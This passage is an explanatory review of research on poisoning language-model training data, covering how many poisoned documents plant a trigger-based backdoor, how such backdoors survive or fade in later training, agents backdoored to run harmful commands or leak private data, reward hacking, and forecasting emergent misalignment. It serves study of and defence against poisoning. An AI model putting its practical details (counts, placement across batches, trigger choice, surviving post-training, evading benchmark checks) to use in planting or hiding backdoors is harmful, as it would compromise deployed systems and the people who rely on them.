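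The team also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. According to a formula they fitted to the results, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in the smallest dataset and about 20 in the largest. Other formulas might fit about as well, but the effect of dataset size is clearly small. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

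*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) found a similar constant in a smaller fine-tuning study, which used datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and Llama models with one and eight billion parameters. The models learned to respond to the trigger almost every time after about 50 poisoned examples, largely regardless of dataset or model size. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), which studied a more complex behaviour, also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. However, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data.

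Training settings can change the number of poisoned examples needed as much as the choice of behaviour does. In their GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, Souly and colleagues needed about 20 at the highest learning rate they tried and 90 at the lowest. A forecast based on a count therefore applies only to the behaviour and training recipe for which the count was measured.

### How long the backdoor lasts

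A backdoor that works right after the model trains on poisoned data may not last through the rest of training. When the team trained the Pythia model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the language-switch backdoor slowly weakened. Its success rate had been near 100% before the clean training however the team mixed in the poison, but it then weakened at different rates depending on the mixture. The team compared only three mixtures, so it drew no conclusion about which one produces the longest-lasting backdoor.

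In one run, they poisoned five batches near the end of pretraining and then finished on clean data. The attack's success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, just as Chang and colleagues' invented facts had faded. Just after poisoning, the model also sometimes switched language for a phrase that only resembled the trigger, but clean training soon stopped this.

Training against the behaviour removed it much faster. Fine-tuning the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models on 50 to 100 examples of German questions answered in English greatly reduced the backdoor's success rate. Similar training on 2,000 examples brought the rate close to zero in the Pythia model.

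Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic fine-tuning. This is an important limit on the main result, because developers nearly always fine-tune a pretrained model before releasing it. The study also covered only simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

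A harder goal can require many more poisoned documents. In a later study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data, then used several stages of clean training to turn their models into agents that run computer commands. The backdoor had to cause a harmful command after all of this training. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiments, a four-billion-parameter model produced the command for only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With 200 times as much poison, or 0.1% of the data, the figure was 20%. Each result comes from a single run.

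### Does the count or the share decide?

These results seem to contradict Gu and colleagues' experiments, in which models learned almost none of a set of biographies below a certain share of the data, however often each one appeared. Part of the conflict disappears once we take model size into account. In those experiments, the threshold share fell as roughly the 1.15 power of model size. In the main poisoning runs, the amount of data grew in direct proportion to model size. The count at the threshold is the share multiplied by the amount of data, so it should change as

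size^(−1.15) × size = size^(−0.15)

Going from 600 million to 13 billion parameters would then lower the count needed by about a third. A threshold in the share therefore predicts a nearly constant count in these runs, slightly lower for larger models, which fits the slow response of the smallest model. This prediction extrapolates from facts to triggers, but it shows that comparing model sizes cannot settle whether count or share matters.

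There is also direct evidence that poisoning works better on larger models. Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, keeping both the number and the share of poisoned documents constant. With the more effective of their two triggers, the attack's average success rate was 13% at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. Three seeds at the middle size gave results from 24% to 84%, so the exact figures are uncertain. The trend may reflect how well larger models keep a backdoor through later training as well as how easily they learn it.

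A better test is to hold model size fixed and change the amount of clean data. In pretraining from scratch, Souly and colleagues did this only for the two smaller models, and only over a fourfold range. If the poisoned share of the data determined whether the attack worked, four times as much data would require four times as many poisoned documents. In the final results, the threshold was between 100 and 250 documents at both ends of the range, so it could have grown by at most 2.5 times. The training curves suggest a smaller change, since attack success rose after roughly the same number of poisoned documents for all three amounts of data.

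A fourfold range is narrow compared with the range developers use. The smaller models in this test were trained on at most 40 tokens per parameter, whereas the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on about 1,900. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would still be enough if a model's size stayed fixed and its training data grew to that ratio.

The fine-tuning experiments covered a hundredfold range of dataset sizes, so they are stronger evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. But the extra clean examples contained no harmful requests, and half of the examples with harmful requests were poisoned at every dataset size. The experiments therefore show that unrelated data hardly dilutes the poison, but they don't test what happens when the added data contains the same kind of request. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding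 clean data can even strengthen the poison in some fine-tuning settings.

### A cheap rule that ordinary text leaves alone

Poisoned documents also give the model less to store than biographies do. Each new person in Gu and colleagues' data added about 48 bits of new facts, whereas all 250 poisoned documents teach the same rule. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 200,000 takes about 18 bits, so a trigger a few tokens long contains about as much information as one biography. This comparison is rough, because the model must also detect the trigger and change its output, but the rule should still take up a tiny part of a model that can hold over a billion bits.

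The trigger rule also lowers the loss more each time it appears, because knowing it improves many predictions in a poisoned document, whereas knowing someone's birth city helps predict only a word or two. This could explain why models learn triggers at lower frequencies than biographies. Scaling Gu and colleagues' threshold to 600 million parameters suggests that a person would need to appear about once in every six million tokens. The 600-million-parameter model learned the trigger rule from one poisoned document in every 48 million tokens.

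By the knapsack argument, a useful rule that needs little capacity has a lower threshold for being learned, but that threshold is still a share of the training data. The number of poisoned documents needed should therefore grow with the amount of clean data. This argument doesn't explain why the amount of clean data matters so little, so something else must keep the clean text from displacing the rule.

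One likely reason is that ordinary text rarely contains the trigger, so training on it barely changes the model's response to the trigger. If clean batches have little effect on the backdoor, the effects of successive poisoned documents add up, and learning the backdoor depends on how many of them the model has trained on. The results on persistence support this. Clean text eroded the language-switch backdoor slowly, over more than a thousand steps, while a hundred examples that contradicted the backdoor greatly weakened it.

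The share of poisoned text does matter when the poison has no trigger. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text when part of their training text was corrupted. The relative rise in perplexity approximately followed a power law in the corrupted share. Without a trigger to help the model separate them, clean and corrupted text affect the same predictions, so more clean text directly offsets the damage.

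The poisoned documents' small overlap with ordinary text cannot be the whole explanation either. Huang and colleagues' inserted tasks also had almost nothing in common with ordinary text, yet what the model learned from them faded when the gaps between examples were long.

A pattern's count and its share of the training data may each matter in a different range. For Gu and colleagues' biographies, only the number of appearances mattered once the share was well above the threshold. The trigger rule may have been above its own threshold in every run so far, which would explain why only the count has seemed to matter. If so, 250 documents should eventually stop being enough as a model of fixed size trains on more clean data.

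The rate of forgetting gives a rough idea of where that might happen. In the 13-billion-parameter runs, a poisoned document appeared about once per billion tokens. Chang and colleagues estimated that a model loses everything it gained from one exposure to a fact after about 105 billion tokens. Spacing 250 documents that far apart would take a dataset of about 26 trillion tokens, less than twice the size of Llama 3's training dataset. The real limit could be far from this figure, because their estimate is an extrapolation and is based on facts rather than triggers.

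### Why packing poison together works less well

The order of the examples matters as well as their number. In the language-switch experiments, poisoned sequences made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch. The higher this share, the more poisoned sequences the model needed in total. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data. Putting more poison into one batch uses up examples without adding steps.

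Huang and colleagues' spacing experiment is consistent with this. The model did worse on a rare task when it saw the examples in large, widely spaced bursts than when the same number were spread out. In both cases, concentrating the examples gave the model fewer separate steps to learn from. A forecaster should therefore count both the examples of a pattern and the batches that contain them.

The two studies agree less clearly on whether the length of the gaps matters. Poisoning every batch, every second batch or every fifth made no difference in Souly and colleagues' experiment when the number of poisoned sequences in each poisoned batch stayed the same. But five steps is a short gap. Chang and colleagues' models lost little of a new fact in that time, and Huang and colleagues' language models did worse only when the gaps were much longer. The poisoning experiment may not have tested gaps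 long enough to matter.

In fine-tuning, the team also tried putting all the poison at the beginning or the end. Poison at the beginning mostly failed because the clean data that followed removed the backdoor. At the end, 100 examples worked but 20 did not, although 20 could be enough at the beginning if little clean data followed. When the learning rate fell steadily during training, poison at the end had little effect because the last updates were very small. Spreading the examples at random worked best. Shuffling a large dataset puts nearly all of a few hundred documents in different batches, so the usual data preparation arranges poison in close to the most effective way.

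### How strong a trigger has to be

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, offer a mathematical explanation of why very rare poison can work. They study a classifier simple enough to solve exactly, trained on two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points a distance α in a fixed direction, and gives them the label of the other class. The shift is the trigger, and α is its strength. In a photograph, a stronger trigger would be a more visible mark. The attack succeeds if the trained model also mislabels new points shifted in the same way.

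The model computes

f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

and chooses the class from the sign of f. The first term makes it an ordinary linear classifier. The second lets it respond to the square of one feature, which is the position of the point along the direction u.

Suppose first that u is fixed before training. A random direction in a space with many dimensions hardly overlaps with the trigger, so the squared term is nearly useless and the model behaves like a linear one. Training on the poisoned points tilts w towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered test point lies a distance α in that direction, so its output shifts by an amount proportional to

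πα × α = πα²

To keep this shift the same as π falls, α has to grow as π^(−1/2).

If the model can learn its feature, u can turn towards the trigger. Training then sets β in proportion to πα². For a triggered point, (u · x)² is about α², so the shift in the output is proportional to

πα² × α² = πα⁴

The required strength now grows only as π^(−1/4). The squared term responds very strongly to distant points and barely to ordinary ones.

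The table applies their formulas for small poison shares to a 90% success rate and a clean model that is right about 93% of the time. Strength is measured in standard deviations of the data along the trigger direction.

| Poison share | Strength needed with fixed features | Strength needed with learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |
| Increase for a hundredfold smaller share | 10 times | About 3.2 times |

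Learning the feature reduces the number of poisoned points the attack needs but does not raise its highest possible success rate, which is about 98.5% in this example for both versions. Accuracy on clean points hardly changes in either case, so checking it would not reveal the backdoor.

Seddik and Seddik confirmed both powers for poison shares between 1% and 36%. They used artificial data and three image collections, but in place of the real images they trained the model on random points with the same averages and spread. In a separate test, poisoning a neural network required weaker triggers when its features could change than when they were frozen.

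The theory is meant to explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant, but it does not predict a constant number. The calculation assumes unlimited training data, so the number of poisoned examples does not appear in it. With a trigger of fixed strength, success depends only on π, the poisoned share of the training data. That share fell by a factor of about 22 between the 600-million-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models. Under the theory, the trigger would then have to be about 2.2 times as strong with learned features, or 4.7 times with fixed ones, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. Learned features make the effect of dilution much smaller but do not remove it.

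### When a stronger trigger backfires

A stronger trigger is not always better for the attacker. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) varied the trigger's strength in the training data but kept it fixed in the test. An attacker who uses a sticker on a road sign might face this situation, because the sticker's size is limited in the real world but not in the poisoned images.

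They found that the success rate rises with training strength, peaks, and then falls. For a linear classifier trained with a squared loss, the weight that the model gives to the trigger direction is approximately

h(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C depend on the data and the poison share. If all three equal 1, training strengths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 give weights of 0.40, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.19. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to recognize that a small weight is enough to fit them. The weaker trigger in the test, multiplied by this small weight, then has little effect on the output.

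The peak is at α = √(B/C). When poison is rare, C is proportional to its share of the data, so the best training strength is proportional to 1/√share. With rarer poison, the effect therefore reverses only at a stronger training trigger. Seddik and Seddik did not find such a peak because they always used the same trigger strength in training and testing, so both increased together.

Flynn and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on two classes of small photographs with 5% of the data poisoned. Accuracy on clean images improved as the training trigger grew stronger. Their explanation is that poisoned examples distort the rest of what the model learns less when they are easy to fit.

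Neither theory describes how a language model learns a trigger during pretraining. Both calculate the solution that fits the data best, so they leave out the order of the examples, forgetting between exposures, and later clean training. Their proofs cover classifiers far simpler than a language model, and neither theory predicts how the amount of poison needed changes with model size. The image experiments used poison shares of 1% or more, thousands of times higher than the 0.00016% in the largest language model. Trigger strength also has no clear meaning in text, where a phrase is either present or absent.

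## When does the number of poisoned examples mislead?

In the experiments where a few hundred poisoned documents were enough, the amount of clean data made little difference. But it can matter a great deal when the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., November 2026) describes poisoned examples that have no effect alone but create a backdoor once the training data also includes similar clean examples.

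### Answering in German

Their main experiment used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that seems unrelated to it. The team told Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for users named Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of numbers, so the poisoned examples contained no German words. For the clean examples, the same model continued lists for users with other names or no name, without the German instruction.

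The team then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on these lists and gave them everyday prompts, such as "Tell me a short story." Copies trained on 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German. Copies trained on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 clean ones answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

Longer training does not explain the difference. Copies trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as the mixture took, still gave no German answers. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate of German answers never rose above 4.0%, and they were about as common for names that had never appeared in training.

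In a second test, the team kept the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the share that was poisoned. The rate of German answers was 0% with no poison, peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and was 0% again when all of them were. So 9,000 poisoned examples created a backdoor that 30,000 did not. When the team repeated the test with newly generated data, the rate at a 30% share was only 36.7%, and the peak moved to a 35% share. The exact shape of the curve is therefore uncertain, but the rate rose and then fell both times.

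### Bird names, reward hacking and digits

The effect does not depend on subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed users named Michael asking for the name of a bird and receiving a 19th-century name no longer in use. Earlier work had shown that training on such names can make a model answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. After training on 600 of these examples, Qwen3-8B answered Michael this way 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users received bird names still in use raised this to 71.9%.

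Both figures are probably too high, because the language model used to judge the answers was lenient. A person checked 220 answers that it had counted in related runs and found a consistent 19th-century persona in only 55.5% of them. The increase would still be large even if nearly half of the answers in these figures had been counted by mistake.

The third experiment involved reward hacking, which means meeting a scoring rule literally while defeating its purpose. In the poisoned examples, an assistant gamed the scoring of simple tasks after being told to care only about passing the grading script. Developers sometimes add such instructions hoping that the model will misbehave only when told to. The clean examples were ordinary answers to similar tasks, with a standard instruction to be helpful.

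Every training set had 970 examples. After training, the team asked the models unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers, such as dangerous advice. Under the grading instruction, a model trained on 970 poisoned examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, while a model trained on 194 poisoned and 776 clean examples did so 15.7% of the time. Under the standard instruction, the second model's rate was 4.5%, about the same as before training.

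This effect is smaller than the others, and the team reported each run at its worst point, which raises the rates slightly. A model trained only on clean examples scored 5.4% by this method, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. But all the runs had the same number of steps, so longer training cannot explain the increase.

The last experiment used a small image classifier already trained on handwritten digits. The team fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When the team put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the model classified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this rate to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%, so the effect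 depended on which digits the clean images showed.

Because the number of training steps was fixed, adding clean images also meant that the classifier saw each poisoned image less often, about 8 times instead of about 38. The backdoor still spread to more digits with the added images than without them.

### Why clean examples can strengthen a trigger

The task and the trigger always appear together in the poisoned examples, so the data does not show which one goes with the unusual behaviour. Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model that has one feature for the task and one for the trigger.

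Suppose the model's output is a weighted sum of the two features, where 1 means that it shows the behaviour fully and 0 that it does not show it at all. Every poisoned example has a task feature of size 3, a trigger feature of size 1 and a target output of 1. The weights then have to satisfy

3 × (task weight) + 1 × (trigger weight) = 1

Many pairs of weights fit. Fine-tuning tends to stay close to the original model, which here means choosing the weights with the smallest sum of squares. That gives a task weight of 0.3 and a trigger weight of 0.1. The task accounts for most of the output because its feature is larger, so the same weight on it produces more output. An everyday question that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the output is only 0.1.

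Adding clean examples with a task feature of 3, no trigger and a target of 0 forces the task weight to be 0, so the trigger weight must be 1 to fit the poisoned examples. The model now outputs 1 for the same everyday question, although the poisoned examples have not changed.

In the full model, training balances fitting the data against keeping the weights small. The fraction of the behaviour that the model attributes to the trigger is, on average,

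L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. The constants *a* and *c* reflect how strongly training holds down the task and trigger weights, and *a* is much smaller than *c*. With the paper's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76.

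As the amount of matching clean data grows, L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This may help explain the near-constant count that Souly and colleagues found. Their training data included plenty of ordinary text without the trigger at every dataset size, so more of it would have added little contrast with the poisoned examples.

Measurements inside the models support this account. Clarke and colleagues found the direction in which an instruction to speak German shifts the original model's internal activity. In a model trained on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, prompts mentioning Michael moved activity about 14% as far in this direction as the instruction did, and prompts with other names moved it 7% as far. In a model trained on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, prompts mentioning Michael moved it about 80% as far, while prompts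 with other names shifted it almost at right angles to this direction.

The formula predicts the peak's location less accurately. When the total number of examples is fixed, it predicts the strongest backdoor at a poison share of √q/(1 + √q), which is 50% if the clean examples match perfectly. The observed peak of 30% would require a *q* of only about 0.18. In the bird experiment, the peak was at 15% or lower, which would require a *q* of 0.03 or less, even though the clean examples contained the same requests.

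The formula also implies that no number of poisoned examples should be enough to teach a backdoor without clean data. But Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, began to learn the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone. With 200,000, it answered Michael in German every time.

### How similar the clean examples must be

The experimental results are consistent with the formula, in which unrelated clean data provides little contrast. Replacing all the clean number lists with general questions and instructions reduced the rate of German answers to 0%. In a set of runs where clean lists alone gave a rate of 33.6%, replacing half the lists lowered the rate to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the replacement answers.

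In the bird experiment, the most effective clean examples gave the modern names of the same birds. With these and 200 poisoned examples out of 5,000, Qwen3-8B adopted the 19th-century persona in 60.1% of its answers to Michael, compared with 39.8% when the clean examples used names from the same 19th-century book that are still in use. General instructions had almost no effect. In the reward hacking experiment, a wider range of clean examples had an effect. A common set of general instructions raised the rate of misaligned answers to 9.7%, while mathematics problems left it at 6.0%, no higher than with poison alone.

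The poisoned prompts also had to differ from the clean ones. When the team removed the names from all the examples in nine versions of the German experiment, the rate was 0% in every version, including some where it had been above 90%.

Some poisons work without clean data. In an experiment with risky financial advice, 200 poisoned examples with a trigger were enough to make at least 44% of answers to triggered prompts misaligned. Clean data mainly stopped the model from giving such answers when the trigger was absent. A developer therefore can't assume that diluting the poison with clean data will strengthen a backdoor, or that it will weaken one.

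### A minimum count that depends on batch size

Contrast cannot make up for too few poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean number lists and 128 examples per batch, the German backdoor appeared somewhere between 400 and 500 poisoned lists.

| Poisoned lists | German answers to Michael at the end of training |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18.0% |
| 650 | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 72.0% |

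Changing the batch size moved this threshold. With 500 poisoned lists, the backdoor never appeared in nine runs with batches of 16, 32 or 64, although these runs took more gradient steps than the others. It appeared in one of three runs with batches of 128 and in all three with batches of 256, though in one of those it never rose above 2%. Batches of 128 contained 0.64 poisoned lists on average and batches of 256 contained 1.27, so the threshold was close to one poisoned list per batch.

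This also limits how much clean data can help. Clean data can reveal the trigger, but too much can dilute it. With 500 poisoned lists and 25,000 clean ones, two runs reached peak rates of 10% and 24%. With 200,000 clean lists, only about a third of batches contained a poisoned list, and the peaks were 0% and 2%.

A model can learn a backdoor from an average of less than one poisoned example per batch. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the backdoor reached at least 42% when batches contained an average of 0.48 of them. Poisoned documents were much rarer than that in the largest pretraining run by Souly and colleagues. The threshold in the number experiment probably reflects how weak each example's signal was, since the lists contained no visible German.

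Other training choices mattered. Gemma-3-4b-it learned the backdoor with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the size of each parameter's update, but never with plain gradient descent, possibly because those runs were too short. Most experiments trained only a small set of added parameters. Updating all the parameters instead produced the backdoor in all nine runs, but it disappeared from six of them before training ended.

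Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and their language models had only about four and eight billion parameters. Their results show that a forecast of a poison's effect based on a count measured without similar clean data can be far too pessimistic or far too optimistic, depending on which side makes it. They do not show how often this happens in ordinary training data.

### Backdoors that have to survive later training

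A constant count can also overestimate the effect of poison. In an October 2026 study, Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive clean post-training. With 250 poisoned documents, the agents never produced the harmful computer command in any of the five runs, which covered three model sizes and two kinds of trigger.

The table gives results for larger amounts of poison with a trigger that does not occur in ordinary text. The last column is the share of about 1,000 triggered prompts for which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

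| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poison share | Prompts with the harmful command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

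Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the dataset predicts these results well. With 50,000 of them, the success rate was 0.6%, 20.8% or 0.8%, depending on the model and dataset. In the largest model, the rate was slightly lower with twenty times as many poisoned documents, 0.8% instead of 1.4%, a difference of about six prompts.

Each row is a single run, so some of the variation is probably chance. When the team trained the largest model with three seeds at a poison share of 0.1%, the rates ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. The table shows the run with the highest rate, which makes the drop at lower shares look steeper than it would on average. The low rates are under 0.1% per attempt but not zero, and the same agents never produced the command without the trigger.

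Counting documents also ignores their length. The poisoned documents in this study averaged about 200 tokens, roughly an eighth as long as those in the gibberish experiments. The 2,500 documents here therefore contained only slightly more tokens in total than the 250 that Souly and colleagues used, though the backdoor was still far weaker in the agents.

Clean post-training did not erase the backdoor at higher shares. In the 0.1% run in the table, the agent produced the command for only 0.2% of prompts straight after pretraining, but for 22.5% after the first stage of post-training and 20.0% at the end. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test, so the test could not detect the backdoor. At lower shares, the model may never have learned the rule firmly, or post-training may have removed it, and a test straight after pretraining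 could not show which.

Later training can leave a strong backdoor almost intact. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned agents on records of web browsing and tool use, some of which taught the agent to leak private data when a trigger appeared. They then rewarded one poisoned agent for completing ordinary tasks. Over three passes through these tasks, its success rate on them rose by about ten percentage points, while its attack success rate fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on completing the task, so it did not penalize leaking data.

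### Some triggers take many more examples

Boisvert and colleagues also found a sharp threshold in the number of poisoned examples. Among about 4,000 training examples of tool use, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 gave an attack success rate of 1%, and 100 gave 97%. Someone who had tested only 40 and 80 might have expected 100 to do little.

For web browsing, the number of poisoned examples needed depended heavily on the trigger. The team compared a trigger made of meaningful text with a random-looking string of request and session codes, testing each at 100 and 500 tokens.

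| Trigger | Attack success with 5% poison | Attack success with 25% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful, 100 tokens | 98.2% | About 100% |
| Meaningful, 500 tokens | 90.9% | About 100% |
| Random, 100 tokens | 8.4% | 59.0% |
| Random, 500 tokens | 0.6% | 67.9% |

In this dataset, 5% is about 2,300 examples and 25% is more than 11,000. In another of the team's web tests, 454 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of 99.1%. So a count that is more than enough for one trigger can be far too low for another, even when the task and harmful action are the same.

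Boisvert and colleagues suggest that random strings are harder to learn because they lack the patterns of natural language. At a share of 25%, the 500-token random trigger did slightly better than the 100-token one, which wouldn't be expected if the difficulty depended only on the amount of information in the trigger. The team tested only one style of random string, made of codes that could look like many other codes on web pages, so a short, distinctive string might be much easier to learn.

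Hu and colleagues found a similar gap in pretraining. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, their four-billion-parameter agents produced the harmful command for 92.7% of prompts if the trigger was a company's name in a file path, but for only 10.5% if it was a string that never occurs in ordinary text. The file-path trigger worked just as well on paths absent from the poisoned data, so the agents had learned a general rule.

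This comparison does not isolate the effect of the trigger, because the prompts also differed. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where running a command from the internet is a fairly natural response. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks such as finding files, so the agent had to depart further from its normal behaviour to run such a command.

The form of the poisoned documents mattered even more. Hu and colleagues wrote them in two ways. With the file-path trigger and the same model size and poison share, one version gave a success rate of 92.7% and the other 3.2%. Model size also mattered in fine-tuning. In the tool-use experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, the same 200 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of 47% in a three-billion-parameter model and 99.7% in a seven-billion-parameter model.

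### Why overall quality is a poor guide to a trigger

Poison can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and this damage follows a smoother pattern than the success of a backdoor. Halder and colleagues (September 2026) trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with poisoned conversations, in which a trigger in the user's message was followed by either random characters or French text.

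The power law they found for the rise in perplexity on clean text, relative to a model trained without poison, was

increase ≈ C × (poison share)^a

where *a* was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. The poisoned examples all contained a trigger, but this did not keep the damage from spreading to text without one.

A fractional power is surprising because a simple argument predicts that *a* is 2. If a small amount of poison moves the parameters a distance proportional to its share, and the clean model is at a smooth minimum of the loss, the loss rises with the square of that distance. A hundredfold cut in the poison share would then reduce the damage by a factor of 10,000. With a power of 1, the same cut would reduce it by a factor of 100, and with a power of one half, by a factor of only 10.

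Halder and colleagues show how a fractional power can arise in a regression problem where a few examples carry very strong signals. Training limits the influence of each example to a cap τ. Raising the cap preserves more information from unusual clean examples, but it also gives poisoned ones more influence. When each direction in the data has only a few clean examples, the extra error is

K/τ^q + C × (poison share) × τ²

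where K and C are constants and *q* is smaller when extreme examples are more common. The first term falls as the cap rises, and the second grows. At the best cap, the total is proportional to the poison share raised to the power q/(q + 2), which is one half when *q* is 2.

If every direction has many clean examples, the power becomes 2 − 2/q, which is 1 when *q* is 2. The power changes because plentiful clean examples dilute the poison in every direction. When they are scarce, a single poisoned example can outweigh them and badly distort the direction it lands on. The result is exact for a simple model, but applying it to language models requires assumptions that Halder and colleagues leave to future work.

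Even a perfect forecast of the rise in perplexity would not show whether a model had learned a particular trigger, because the curves come from clean text, which does not contain the trigger. Adding some triggered passages to the test would barely help, because they would have little effect on the average. If one passage in 10,000 contained the trigger, and the backdoor raised the average loss on that passage from 3 to 10, the overall loss would rise by 0.0007 and perplexity by about 0.07%. A change that small would be easy to miss among the ordinary differences between training runs.

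The agents that Hu and colleagues trained are a real example of this problem. After pretraining, their poisoned four-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, some of the poisoned models produced the harmful command on more than 90% of triggered prompts, while others almost never did.

The opposite error is possible too. Random characters in the training data can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text even if it never connects them with the trigger.

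## Can we forecast which dangerous behaviours a model will pick up?

A developer who worries about dangerous behaviour may want three forecasts. The first, made before training, is whether the model will learn a known bad pattern in the data, such as insecure code. The second is whether the data will produce a behaviour that nobody has thought to look for. The third, made after training, is how often the model will misbehave in millions of conversations when a test of a thousand found no misbehaviour.

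These problems arise in practice. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. After release, it turned out that this dataset had made the model more dishonest.

### Measuring a trait inside the model

Training a model on a narrow subject can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They called this emergent misalignment. To forecast it, we have to predict changes in the model's general character as well as in its code.

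Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed measuring such changes with persona vectors, also in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a written description of the trait. It compares the model's average activity in two groups of responses:

v = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it)

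The score of any other activity *h* is its projection onto this direction, (h · v)/|v|. For example, if v is (3, 4), an *h* of (2, 1) scores 2 and an *h* of (1, −1) scores −0.2. Runjin Chen's team proposed scoring training data this way and flagging high-scoring datasets before fine-tuning.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moves a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then shows the trait. We can only measure that movement after fine-tuning, so a forecast would have to predict it from the dataset's score, and sometimes the score can't predict it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, number lists that had no effect alone made a model answer in German when they were mixed with clean lists. A score based on the suspect lists would be the same in both cases, and averaging in the clean lists would probably lower it.

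Other teams have built on the idea. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that combining such vectors with gradients improves the accuracy of tracing a trait to training examples. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) defines the task of predicting unintended behaviour from a whole dataset before training, but leaves finding the responsible examples to later work. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) measures seven trait directions on 115 neutral prompts at every checkpoint, which could give a warning during training but not before it.

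### How much bad data is too much?

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad answers. They then asked each fine-tuned model 44 questions that might draw out malicious or unethical answers. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% of the answers were insecure.

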